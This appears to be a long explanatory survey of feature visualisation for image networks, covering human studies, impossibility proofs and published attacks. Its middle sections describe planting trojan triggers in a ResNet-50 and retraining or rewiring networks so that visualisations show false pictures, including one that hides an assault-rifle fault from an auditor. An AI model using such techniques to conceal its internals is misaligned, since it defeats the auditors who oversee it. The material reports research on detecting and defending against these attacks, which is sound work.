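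Other measures include those in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which computes how easy it is to see what a feature's example images have in common and how many distinct meanings they contain. The paper checks these measures against people's judgements in user studies.

### Right answers by elimination

Colin and colleagues exposed another weakness of the two-photograph task in 2026. A participant can get the right answer by working out what does not activate the unit. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two photographs does too, the participant can reject that photograph and choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

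To measure the effect, they repeated trials from the 2023 experiment for a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These give almost no information about what activates the unit, so anyone relying on them should score 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50, and 46 other people scored 53.6% for the transformer. Both results were significantly above chance.

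Because these baselines differ, comparing raw scores doesn't reliably show which network is easier to understand. In the 2023 experiment, the ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%, but it gained less over its own baseline, 23 points compared with the transformer's 26 or 27.

Rankings of networks that differ by a few points are no longer reliable, and nobody knows the baselines of the seven networks that Colin and colleagues did not check. The broader finding, that newer networks are not much easier to understand, holds up better for the two they checked. After the correction, those two differ by only 3 or 4 points, well below the 10-point difference that the 2023 researchers had chosen as important.

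The advantage of photographs over generated pictures doesn't depend on elimination. In the layout with a single reference image, Borowski and colleagues showed no weakly activating images, and people were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with generated pictures (65%). The 2021 task with covered photographs also used only strongly activating references and measured its baseline directly.

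Elimination may not always be a shortcut. People can learn about a unit from the images that activate it least, and three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that such images had played an important part in their decisions. Using them is legitimate if the aim is only to predict activations, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the score as a measure of whether people know what the unit detects.

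The Machine Interpretability Score uses weakly activating references in the same way, so it probably has the same problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes similar shortcuts in the public data that researchers use to evaluate automated explanations, and warns that people could use the shortcuts to inflate scores.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues showed people no second image in their main experiment, so participants could not answer by elimination. Participants instead clicked on or described the features of six vision transformers. The researchers also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, to avoid units with several meanings.

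To score a click, they use a heatmap of where the feature is active in the new photograph. They find the percentile $p$ of the clicked point among all the pixels, and the percentile $p_\mu$ of the heatmap's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the feature is active in a small area, so that 70% of the pixels lie below the average. A click at the 91st percentile scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.21/0.30 = 0.85$, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

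The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a point of average activity. In this example, 70% of random clicks would land on points of below-average activity, with a mean score of 0.25. The other 30% would have a mean score of 0.75, giving 0.40 overall. The baseline for random clicking still varies with the shape of the heatmap. It is lower for features confined to small areas, so this flaw can't explain why people did better on them.

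The median click score, multiplied by 100, was 86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained with class labels, and 80.3 for its smaller version, ViT-S. Among the general-purpose models, CLIP scored 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. All four are about the size of ViT-B, so ViT-B is the fair comparison.

That gap depends partly on how the researchers make the heatmaps. When they scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained clearly behind, at 64.9 and 57.8. The evidence that people find those two harder is therefore stronger than the evidence about general-purpose models as a group.

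The descriptions gave similar results. One measure used CLIP's embeddings to compare each description with the most active regions of the nine example photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features would score about 0.19. The two models trained with labels scored 0.27, and the others scored between 0.253 and 0.266. A second measure compared different people's descriptions of the same feature. ViT-B scored 0.519 and ViT-S 0.493, while the general-purpose models scored between 0.433 and 0.458. CLIP was itself one of the models under study, but the first measure gave similar results with six other models in its place.

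Colin and colleagues conclude that how easily people can understand a model's features has little to do with how well the model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. For one pair of measures, the correlation was −0.77 and still not statistically significant. The data are compatible with both no relationship and the moderate negative one found with the automated score across 835 networks.

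The click task also has no control condition in which people click without seeing an explanation. People may tend to click on the main object in a photograph anyway, and in the 2021 experiment a rule based on the main object did better than chance. We can't calculate how much the explanation helped without knowing how people would click on the same photographs unaided.

This experiment also cannot settle whether generated pictures are useful for the newest networks. In a multiple-choice test by Görgün and colleagues, VITAL's pictures did better than those from older methods, so the pictures from 2017 may understate what the best methods can do. Colin and colleagues used MACO, which is also newer, but every participant saw its picture together with nine photographs and their heatmaps, so someone who ignored the generated picture might have done just as well.

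## Tests on networks that researchers have altered

It is hard to tell whether a picture of a unit is right, because nobody can look up what a trained network has learned. When researchers alter a network themselves, they know part of the answer in advance. Some have planted a feature and checked whether the pictures show it. Others have tried to change the pictures while keeping the network's behaviour the same.

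### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault, known as a trojan, links a trigger to a wrong answer. To plant them, they altered or relabelled a small share of the training images and trained the network for two more passes through the data. For one trojan, they took photographs that happened to contain a fork and labelled them "cicada". With all 12 trojans planted, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower than before.

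| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | The look of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers then tried seven existing methods of synthesising images and two new ones. Four of the seven were forms of feature visualisation. They maximised either the logit of the wrong class or the activations of the inner units that contributed most to it, and searched either in Fourier coordinates or through a small network that draws the image. Most of the other methods made patches that push the network towards the wrong class when pasted into a photograph.

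Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 people. For each trojan, participants looked at ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all the methods.

The best single method helped people find the trigger 49% of the time. The most successful methods included two that make patches with an image generator and one that searches for real image patches with a similar effect. The group that saw the results of all the methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the style triggers.

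Feature visualisation was among the worst methods when it used Fourier coordinates, but among the better ones when it maximised the class logit through the small drawing network. Both searches had the same target in the same network, so the choice of coordinates affected whether people could recognise the trigger. Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of the class logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents a trigger across many units, and that many of the units they visualised had little to do with it.

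These methods scored low, but other tools did badly even with more help. The researchers also tested 16 methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. They gave these methods images that already contained the trigger, and many still struggled to beat a program that only marks edges.

The test may also be easier than finding a natural fault, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's answer, and people only had to recognise the trigger in a short list.

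### Naming triggers without a list

The same network contained four more triggers, which the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the original 12 triggers, name the secret ones by any method, or do both. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18% to 40% of images.

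Two of the five entries named all four. Yun and colleagues, who also set a new record on the original task, trained an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer, with a penalty for patches that look like the wrong class itself. Angus Nicolson's entry used words instead of pictures. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the method, which trains a simple converter from CLIP's embeddings to the activations of the network under study. The converter turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in that network, and the gradient then shows how strongly a step in that direction would raise a class's score.

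These results are impressive because naming a trigger unprompted is much harder than picking it from eight options. But both methods can use a clean network for comparison. Nicolson's automated version, for example, looks for words that affect the altered network but not an ordinary one. Someone examining an unfamiliar network may not have a clean version of it.

The entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation named three of the four trojans and mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. It used the method introduced by Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) in *Prototype Generation*, which changes the pixels directly and applies only weak regularisers. Maximising a class's logit tended to produce the features the network had learned from ordinary training, which hid the trojans. For the competition, they therefore switched to a target based on cosine similarity, but this did not eliminate the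 problem.

A single picture may show only one of the things that raise a logit, so a trigger that works on a third of photographs may never appear in a picture of the class, even though it causes real errors. The diversity term should help, but Tagade and Rumbelow found that it needed careful tuning and probably more pictures at once.

### A circuit that gives a unit a false picture

Besides missing a feature, a picture can show something the unit never responds to in a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which this happens in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images.

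Their first construction is a circuit of six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Unit E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. Two intermediate units, B and C, combine these signals, and the final unit A adds the results:

$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE) \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k) \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ must be at least as large as the activations that the circuit has to block. Let $k$ be 10, and suppose that a photograph of a feather gives $E = 1$, $D = 0$ and $F = 5$. Then $B = \max(0, 0 - 10) = 0$ and $C = \max(0, 5 + 10 - 10) = 5$, so $A = 5$. A photograph of a doughnut might give $D = 6$ and $F = 0$, in which case $B$ and $C$ are both zero, and so is $A$. When the input is a photograph, $A$ therefore detects feathers.

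During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0. Unit C becomes $\max(0, F - 10)$, which is zero unless $F$ exceeds 10, and unit B equals $D$. If $D$ is 3, then $A$ is 3, and the only way to raise $A$ is to raise $D$. Following the gradient therefore produces a picture of a doughnut.

The trick depends on E recognising a visualisation at every stage of the search. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of new examples correctly. It was just as accurate when they switched off the random shifts and rotations, although this changes the pictures considerably.

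The researchers added a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, so that each unit's visualisation showed another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744% because E misclassifies some photographs as visualisations. In another version, they replaced D with a unit whose filter was a picture of the Mona Lisa, and the visualisation then showed that picture.

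Anyone who inspects the structure of such a network could find the extra parts. The pictures of the original units D and F also remain correct, so only A's picture is misleading. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a known trick is easy to detect. They wanted to prove that a unit's picture and its response to photographs can be completely independent.

### Silent units

Their second construction needs no classifier and relies instead on the fact that visualisations often activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers place a silent unit, which outputs zero for every photograph in the training set, beside an existing unit and add its output to the existing unit's.

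A silent unit computes a weighted sum $s$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, s + b)$, where $b$ is a large negative number. Suppose $s$ never exceeds 20 for a photograph, so the researchers set $b$ to −20. The unit then outputs 0 for a photograph with $s = 15$. If a search raises $s$ to 100, the unit outputs 80.

The silent unit's filter combines the original unit's filter with an unrelated pattern. As the search raises the original unit's activation, it also raises $s$ until the silent unit switches on. From then on, the unrelated pattern dominates the gradient and steers the search towards a picture the researchers chose.

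Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to a layer of ResNet-50 with 512 units. All 512 pictures became almost identical, and accuracy on ImageNet did not change. The altered network gave the same answer as the original on all 10,000 photographs from a newer test set. The method also worked on earlier layers and when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

The method separates photographs from visualisations less cleanly in adversarially trained networks, where the two produce more similar activations. For some units, a few photographs produced higher activations than the visualisation. The researchers had to let the silent units switch on for the 1% of photographs with the strongest activations, which lowered accuracy from 63.924% to 63.784%.

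That result suggests that stopping the search at the activation levels found in photographs would be a partial remedy, because it should leave the silent units switched off. Zhou and colleagues' sampling method sets the average activation in advance, so it might resist this trick. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a search could work, but they expect attackers to adapt, as they have to defences against adversarial examples.

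### Retraining a network to change its pictures

Extra units leave traces in a network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar result by changing only the weights. They retrain the network so that, in the region through which a search usually passes, the unit's activation follows

$$\phi(q) = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q^t - q \rVert^2 + C$$

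where $q$ is the current image, $q^t$ is the picture that the attacker wants, and $\gamma$ and $C$ are constants. The gradient of this function is $\gamma(q^t - q)$, which points straight at the chosen picture. With a step size of $\epsilon$, each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the distance, and less than 1% remains after 44 steps.

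The function needs this shape only near the usual starting noise and the chosen picture, and along the path between them. Photographs mostly lie elsewhere, so the retraining also includes a term that keeps the layer's activations for photographs close to their original values. The proof that the search reaches the chosen picture covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked in experiments with regularisers.

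In a ResNet-50, the researchers changed the picture for "wolf spider" to resemble a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new picture had the dog's eyes, its spotted coat and the ball's green colour, but not the layout of the photograph. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. Putting more weight on the manipulation eventually damaged the network without improving the picture. In one such run, accuracy dropped to 22% and the picture looked less like the Dalmatian than before.

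Larger networks were easier to manipulate. On a ten-class task, the narrowest classifiers lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5.

Bareeva and colleagues also built an example in which a false picture could hide a fault from an auditor. They built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to treat assault rifles as harmless. Before the manipulation, an auditor could have visualised the feature for assault rifles, recognised what it was and traced the fault. Afterwards, the picture showed a gentoo penguin, although the feature still separated photographs of assault rifles perfectly from others. The detector still let every assault rifle through and recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

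The researchers propose a simple defence: looking at the real photographs that activate the feature most. For the rifle feature, the top 100 photographs before and after the attack had about 91 in common, and none showed a gentoo penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although a photograph of a Dalmatian ranked first. The defence works because this attack is designed to preserve the response to photographs. It also needs a collection of photographs that includes the hidden feature, so an auditor with no pictures of rifles would not find the rifle feature this way.

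### Changing the photographs as well

Altering a network can also change which photographs most activate its channels. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet so that each channel in its last convolutional layer responded less to the ten photographs that had activated it most. A second term in the training objective kept the network's outputs close to the original ones. In the channels the paper shows, other photographs, usually of different subjects, replaced all of the original top ones. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

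The researchers attacked the whole layer because changing one channel proves little, since setting a single channel's weights to zero lowers accuracy by only 0.2%. They also checked whether each channel's old role had moved to another channel, and found little sign of it.

In a more targeted version, the researchers made goldfish photographs rank among those that activated many channels most strongly. The synthetic pictures barely changed. One still suggested that its channel detected cats, even though most of the channel's top photographs were of goldfish. The synthetic picture was probably a better guide than those photographs to most of the channel's behaviour.

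In these attacks, unlike in the fooling circuit, the new top photographs really are the ones that excite the altered channels most. After the attack on the last convolutional layer, an altered channel would rank two randomly chosen images in the same order as the original channel about 77% of the time, judging by the average rank correlation. The attack changes the units somewhat but barely changes the network's answers. The experiment shows that a network can compute nearly the same answers in different ways, and that the top few photographs reveal little about a channel.

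That freedom could help someone hide a bias. Nanfack and colleagues found 200 units whose top photographs related to people, and retrained AlexNet so that the units' activations differed less between men and women. For one unit, the balance of men and women in the top 30 photographs almost doubled. But the network was hardly any fairer. The attack reduced the gap between its recognition rates for male and female baseball players only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

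Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) showed in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* that an attacker can change both the generated pictures and the top-ranked photographs. This makes comparing the two a less reliable safeguard than it would be against the earlier attacks, each of which mainly changed one or the other. Their method, ProxPulse, takes a target photograph and raises the activations of every image within a small distance of it. This creates a peak that the search for a generated picture can reach, and it also moves photographs similar to the target to the top of the ranking. In two layers of AlexNet, most channels ended up with the same top photographs and very similar generated pictures.

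Researchers can also trace the weights that produce a unit's activation, as the curve detector team did. An automated version of this approach, which removes the least important weights, withstood ProxPulse fairly well. Nanfack and colleagues then designed another attack that changed which weights appeared important, so this check can fail too.

Bareeva and colleagues object that ProxPulse preserves the network's answers but makes no explicit attempt to preserve its internal activations. It may therefore change how the network works as well as what the pictures show. If so, the new pictures may partly describe the changed network accurately. This objection makes ProxPulse weaker evidence that the pictures are unreliable, but it doesn't much help an auditor, who sees only the altered network and can't compare it with the original.

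All of these manipulations require control over the network. They are a serious objection to relying on feature visualisation when a company has a reason to hide something from a regulator, but a much weaker one when researchers trained the network themselves, because ordinary training does not reward a network for producing false pictures.

### Comparing activations in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues therefore devised a check that does not require altering the network. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, in the earlier layers as well as the final one. In the fooling circuit, photographs and visualisations activate unit A through different units. Geirhos and colleagues also prove limits on what a unit's strongest input can reveal, but the check is purely empirical.

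The researchers used an unaltered GoogLeNet and standard pictures of units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs with visualisations of the same class. They then put the last result on a scale set by the other two:

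$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Suppose photographs of the same class have an average correlation of 0.40 in some layer, and photographs of different classes have an average correlation of 0.30. If the visualisations and photographs of a class have a correlation of 0.31, the normalised similarity is 0.1. A score of 1 would mean the visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another.

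The score was close to zero for about the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat was roughly as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The low scores extend from the earliest layers into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat ought to look more like a cat. We might expect some difference in the earliest layers, since a picture can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object.

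A reviewer suggested that any unusual image would fail the check. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains none of the network's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were much more similar to one another than the visualisations were to photographs of their class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, but the visualisations may fail because they are much stranger than either collection.

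The comparison could still penalise differences in layout too heavily, because it matches activations position by position, with 802,816 values in the largest layer. A picture with ears and whiskers scattered across it might activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Photographs of cats also differ in layout, which lowers the upper baseline, but photographs of any subject tend to have similarities in composition that visualisations lack. Comparing each channel's average activation would show how much of the gap comes from position.

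Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broader claim than the evidence allows. They ran the check on one network and one method, the Fourier method of 2017, and the amount of computation required limited them to ten classes with ten pictures each. They also looked only at units in the last layer, whose pictures pass through the whole network and so have the most opportunities to go wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about units near the input, such as the curve detectors, for which there is independent evidence. Generated pictures also gave people some help in predicting the activations of inner units, so those pictures must carry some information about photographs.

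The check gives good reason not to treat a realistic detail in a class picture as proof of how the network recognises that class. The researchers recommend running it on every new method.

Some newer methods address the same problem. Tagade and Rumbelow compared the internal activations of their pictures with those of natural images, and report that the two follow similar paths through the network. This is close to what the check measures, and it suggests that the failure is limited to particular methods. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts its search from a real photograph, which might also keep the activations closer to natural ones.

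A high score would mean less for a method like VITAL, which is designed to match the activations of real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training images show cows only on grass. If a unit responds to the grass alone, a realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check but misrepresent what the unit detects. Real photographs of cows would pass for the same reason.

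## What a proof says about knowing only the strongest input

Even if a perfect search could find the image that activates a unit most, we would still have to work out how the unit responds to every other image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that we can guarantee little about those responses from the extremes alone.

### Two units with the same extremes

Consider an image of one pixel, with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1. Two units have activations that increase continuously with $x$, from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. The first unit's activation rises slowly, reaching only 0.01 at $x = 0.5$, and then climbs steeply. The second unit's activation climbs steeply at first and is already 0.99 at $x = 0.5$.

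Feature visualisation gives the same result for both units, with a white pixel as the strongest input and a black one as the weakest. Someone who knows only this result can't tell which unit they have. If they guess 0.5 for the activation at $x = 0.5$, they will be wrong by 0.49 for either unit. Any other guess would be further off for one of them.

The general version has the same parts. A function $f$ takes an image, written as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation returns the images with the lowest and highest activations, together with those activations:

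$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

This is more than researchers get in practice, because a real search may miss the true maximum. A decoder $D$ is any rule that predicts $f$ for every image from these four items, such as a formula or a person who looks at the pictures and guesses. The decoder's error, $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$, is the largest gap between prediction and activation on any image.

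### What a decoder can guarantee

Proposition 1 gives a guarantee that is always available. For some decoder $D$, every function $f$ satisfies

$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For every image, the decoder predicts the value halfway between the unit's lowest and highest activations. If a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.3. Computing this guess requires the two activations but not the pictures.

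Theorem 1 rules out a better guarantee for several classes of function, including neural networks. For any decoder $D$ and any function $f$ in such a class, the class also contains a function $f'$ with the same visualisation as $f$ and

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses a pair of functions like the two units above. One stays at $f_{\min}$ until halfway between the two extreme images and then rises, while the other has already reached $f_{\max}$ by the halfway point. The decoder receives the same four items for both, so it must make the same prediction. If $f_{\min}$ is 0.2, $f_{\max}$ is 0.8 and the decoder predicts 0.6 at the halfway point, it is wrong by 0.4 for the first function. Any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.3 for one of the two functions.

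The functions in the proof have flat stretches, so several images tie for strongest or weakest. Giving these stretches small slopes, like those of the one-pixel units, removes the ties but reduces the unavoidable error only slightly.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, which is to say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let $m$ be the value halfway between them, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be 1 where the statement in its subscript is true and 0 where it is false. In the form that the paper's appendix proves, every function $f$ that isn't constant has a counterpart $f'$ in its class with the same visualisation and

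$$\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m} \rVert_\infty \ge 1$$

So the decoder picks the wrong side for at least one image. The same pair of functions proves this, because at the halfway point one is at the minimum and the other at the maximum.

Both theorems measure the error on the worst single image, but the average error can be almost as large. Suppose the first one-pixel unit stays near 0 until $x = 0.99$, and the second is already near 1 at $x = 0.01$. Their activations then differ by nearly 1 at almost every brightness, so any decoder has an average error of nearly 0.5 for at least one of them.

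### Which extra knowledge helps

We usually know something about a function before we visualise it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore considered a series of assumptions about it, from none to very strong.

| What we know about the function | Can we predict its value, even approximately? | Can we tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
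| It is a network trained to fit some data as well as possible | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it never falls, or never rises, as pixels get brighter) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with two or more inputs | No | No |
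| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no decoder is guaranteed to succeed on every function in the class. A decoder may still be right about a particular function, even if only by luck.

Knowing the function is a neural network doesn't help, because a large enough network can compute any function made of straight pieces, including both functions in the proof. Knowing the network was trained doesn't help either, because for each of the two functions, some set of training data would produce it. This assumes we know nothing about the data, but researchers usually know a good deal about their training photographs, and the table doesn't cover that case.

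Convexity rules out many functions, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that the worst error is still at least a quarter of the range. A steeper example than theirs raises this bound to nearly half the range. Compare the straight line $f(x) = x$ with a function that stays at 0 until $x = 0.99$ and then rises to 1. Both are convex and have the same extremes, but they differ by 0.99 at $x = 0.99$, so any single estimate there is off by at least 0.495 for one of them.

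Two points determine an affine function of one input, but not of two. Let one unit compute $x_1$, the brightness of the first pixel, and another compute $1 - x_2$, the darkness of the second. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The maximising image shows which way to change the pixels, but not how much each one affects the output.

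A regulariser could solve this particular problem. If the search limits the overall size of the pixel values, as Erhan and colleagues did, instead of limiting each value separately, the best image is a scaled copy of the unit's weights, so it also shows how much each pixel matters.

The remaining case is a function that can't change faster than a known rate. A rate of $L$ means that changing every pixel by at most 0.1 changes the activation by at most $0.1L$. Suppose a one-pixel unit's activation again runs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and $L$ is 1.2. At $x = 0.5$ the activation can't be above 0.6, and it can't be below 0.4 or it would not reach 1 by $x = 1$. It must be closer to the minimum when $x$ is below about 0.42, and closer to the maximum when $x$ is above about 0.58. If $L$ is 2, the limit doesn't narrow the activation at $x = 0.5$, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

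Ordinary classifiers are unlikely to meet such a strict limit, as adversarial examples show. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, so in theory its visualisations should be more reliable. However, the silent units still produced false pictures in one adversarially trained network.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems would be true even if feature visualisation worked on nearly every unit that training produces, because a guarantee has to cover the exceptions too. So they don't show that pictures of real units are usually misleading. Similarly, no finite set of test photographs can guarantee how a network will respond to a new one, but testing on photographs is still useful.

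Geirhos and colleagues explain that Theorem 2 is consistent with the experiments in which people did better than chance with generated pictures. Participants only had to choose between two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range, which is easier than predicting the unit's response to any image. People can also be right about one unit even though they would have been wrong about another possible unit with the same pictures.

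Geirhos and colleagues add that people who beat chance on the first unit would therefore do worse than chance on the second. How much this matters depends on how often training produces units of the second kind, which nobody knows. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, so training could plausibly learn them. This is a fair reply to the objection that the proof relies on bizarre functions, but it doesn't show that training on photographs often produces such units. They accept that the likelihood may depend on the data, and leave the question open because answering it would require a much better theory of what training produces.

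The theory suggests that units closer to a weighted sum should be easier to understand from their pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet for which they already had scores from people. They started a search from each of a unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how much the direction of the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. But how far the whole search strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the second result is a good reason for caution.

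### Looking between the extremes

The theorems cover a visualisation that returns only two images. Geirhos and colleagues say the argument extends to a unit's five or ten most activating photographs, because two functions can have the same peaks but differ near them.

Intermediate activations can help much more. A single measurement at $x = 0.5$ would distinguish the two one-pixel units. If we know that a unit's activation only rises with brightness, nine evenly spaced measurements between the extremes guarantee an average error of at most 0.05. We can't cover real images this way, because the number of combinations of pixel values grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

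Some studies of trained networks suggest that mid-range activations contain information that the strongest ones lack. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that was revealed by examples from the middle of the range but not by the most activating ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), researchers masked activations of different sizes and concluded that networks use all of them, although some seemed unspecialised and less important.

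Random sampling can provide a guarantee if we ask for less. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider methods that match a unit to one concept from a fixed list. One simple score is the share of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. Let $\hat{s}(c)$ be the score of concept $c$ on $n$ randomly chosen images, and $s(c)$ its true score over all images of the same kind. With a list of $|C|$ concepts, the following holds for all of them at once with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$:

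$$|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.023. The concept that scores highest on the sample is then at most 0.046 worse than the best on the list. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula because the guarantee covers agreement on typical images, not the unit's response to every possible image.

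The best concept on the list may still describe the unit poorly. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated cases, the unit and the concept agree on 95% of images, mainly because in most images the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. The concept appears in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit. Intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses, would reveal the mismatch, but it counts only images that activate the unit or contain the concept. In this case, only about 500 of the 10,000 images count, so the margin of error grows to about 0.10.

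### Similar limits on other explanations

Other ways of explaining a network have similar limits. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a share of the credit for the network's answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that several popular versions can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study explanations of single decisions made from tables of data. One such explanation is the gradient at an input. If a function can bend arbitrarily fast, we can give it any gradient at that input by changing it only in a tiny surrounding region, so we can't reliably infer anything about other inputs from the gradient. This remains true for any finite number of such explanations. The gradient becomes informative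 once we know that it can change only slowly. But Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty, and they leave conclusions that are very probable but not certain to future work.

Even if we know all of a network's outputs, we may not know how it computes them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in small trained networks, several circuits could each fully explain the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

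Practical advice in this literature is fairly consistent. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend on a conference poster that researchers use feature visualisation to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. In the paper, they also advise combining it with dataset examples and other methods. For stronger guarantees, they suggest moving away from activation maximisation or building networks with a simpler structure. Günther and colleagues likewise accept uninformative explanations for exploring data and finding bugs, but not where people need to rely on them. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once researchers define exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods.

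## The 2022 report that nonsense words made DALL-E 2 draw birds and insects

At the end of May 2022, Giannis Daras, a PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a "secret language". He linked to a short paper he had written with Alexandros Dimakis, a professor there. They later presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

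### Copying the writing out of the pictures

DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI asked it for a sign saying "Deep Learning", one result read "Deinp Lerpt". Daras and Dimakis tested words from such writing rather than dismissing it as noise.

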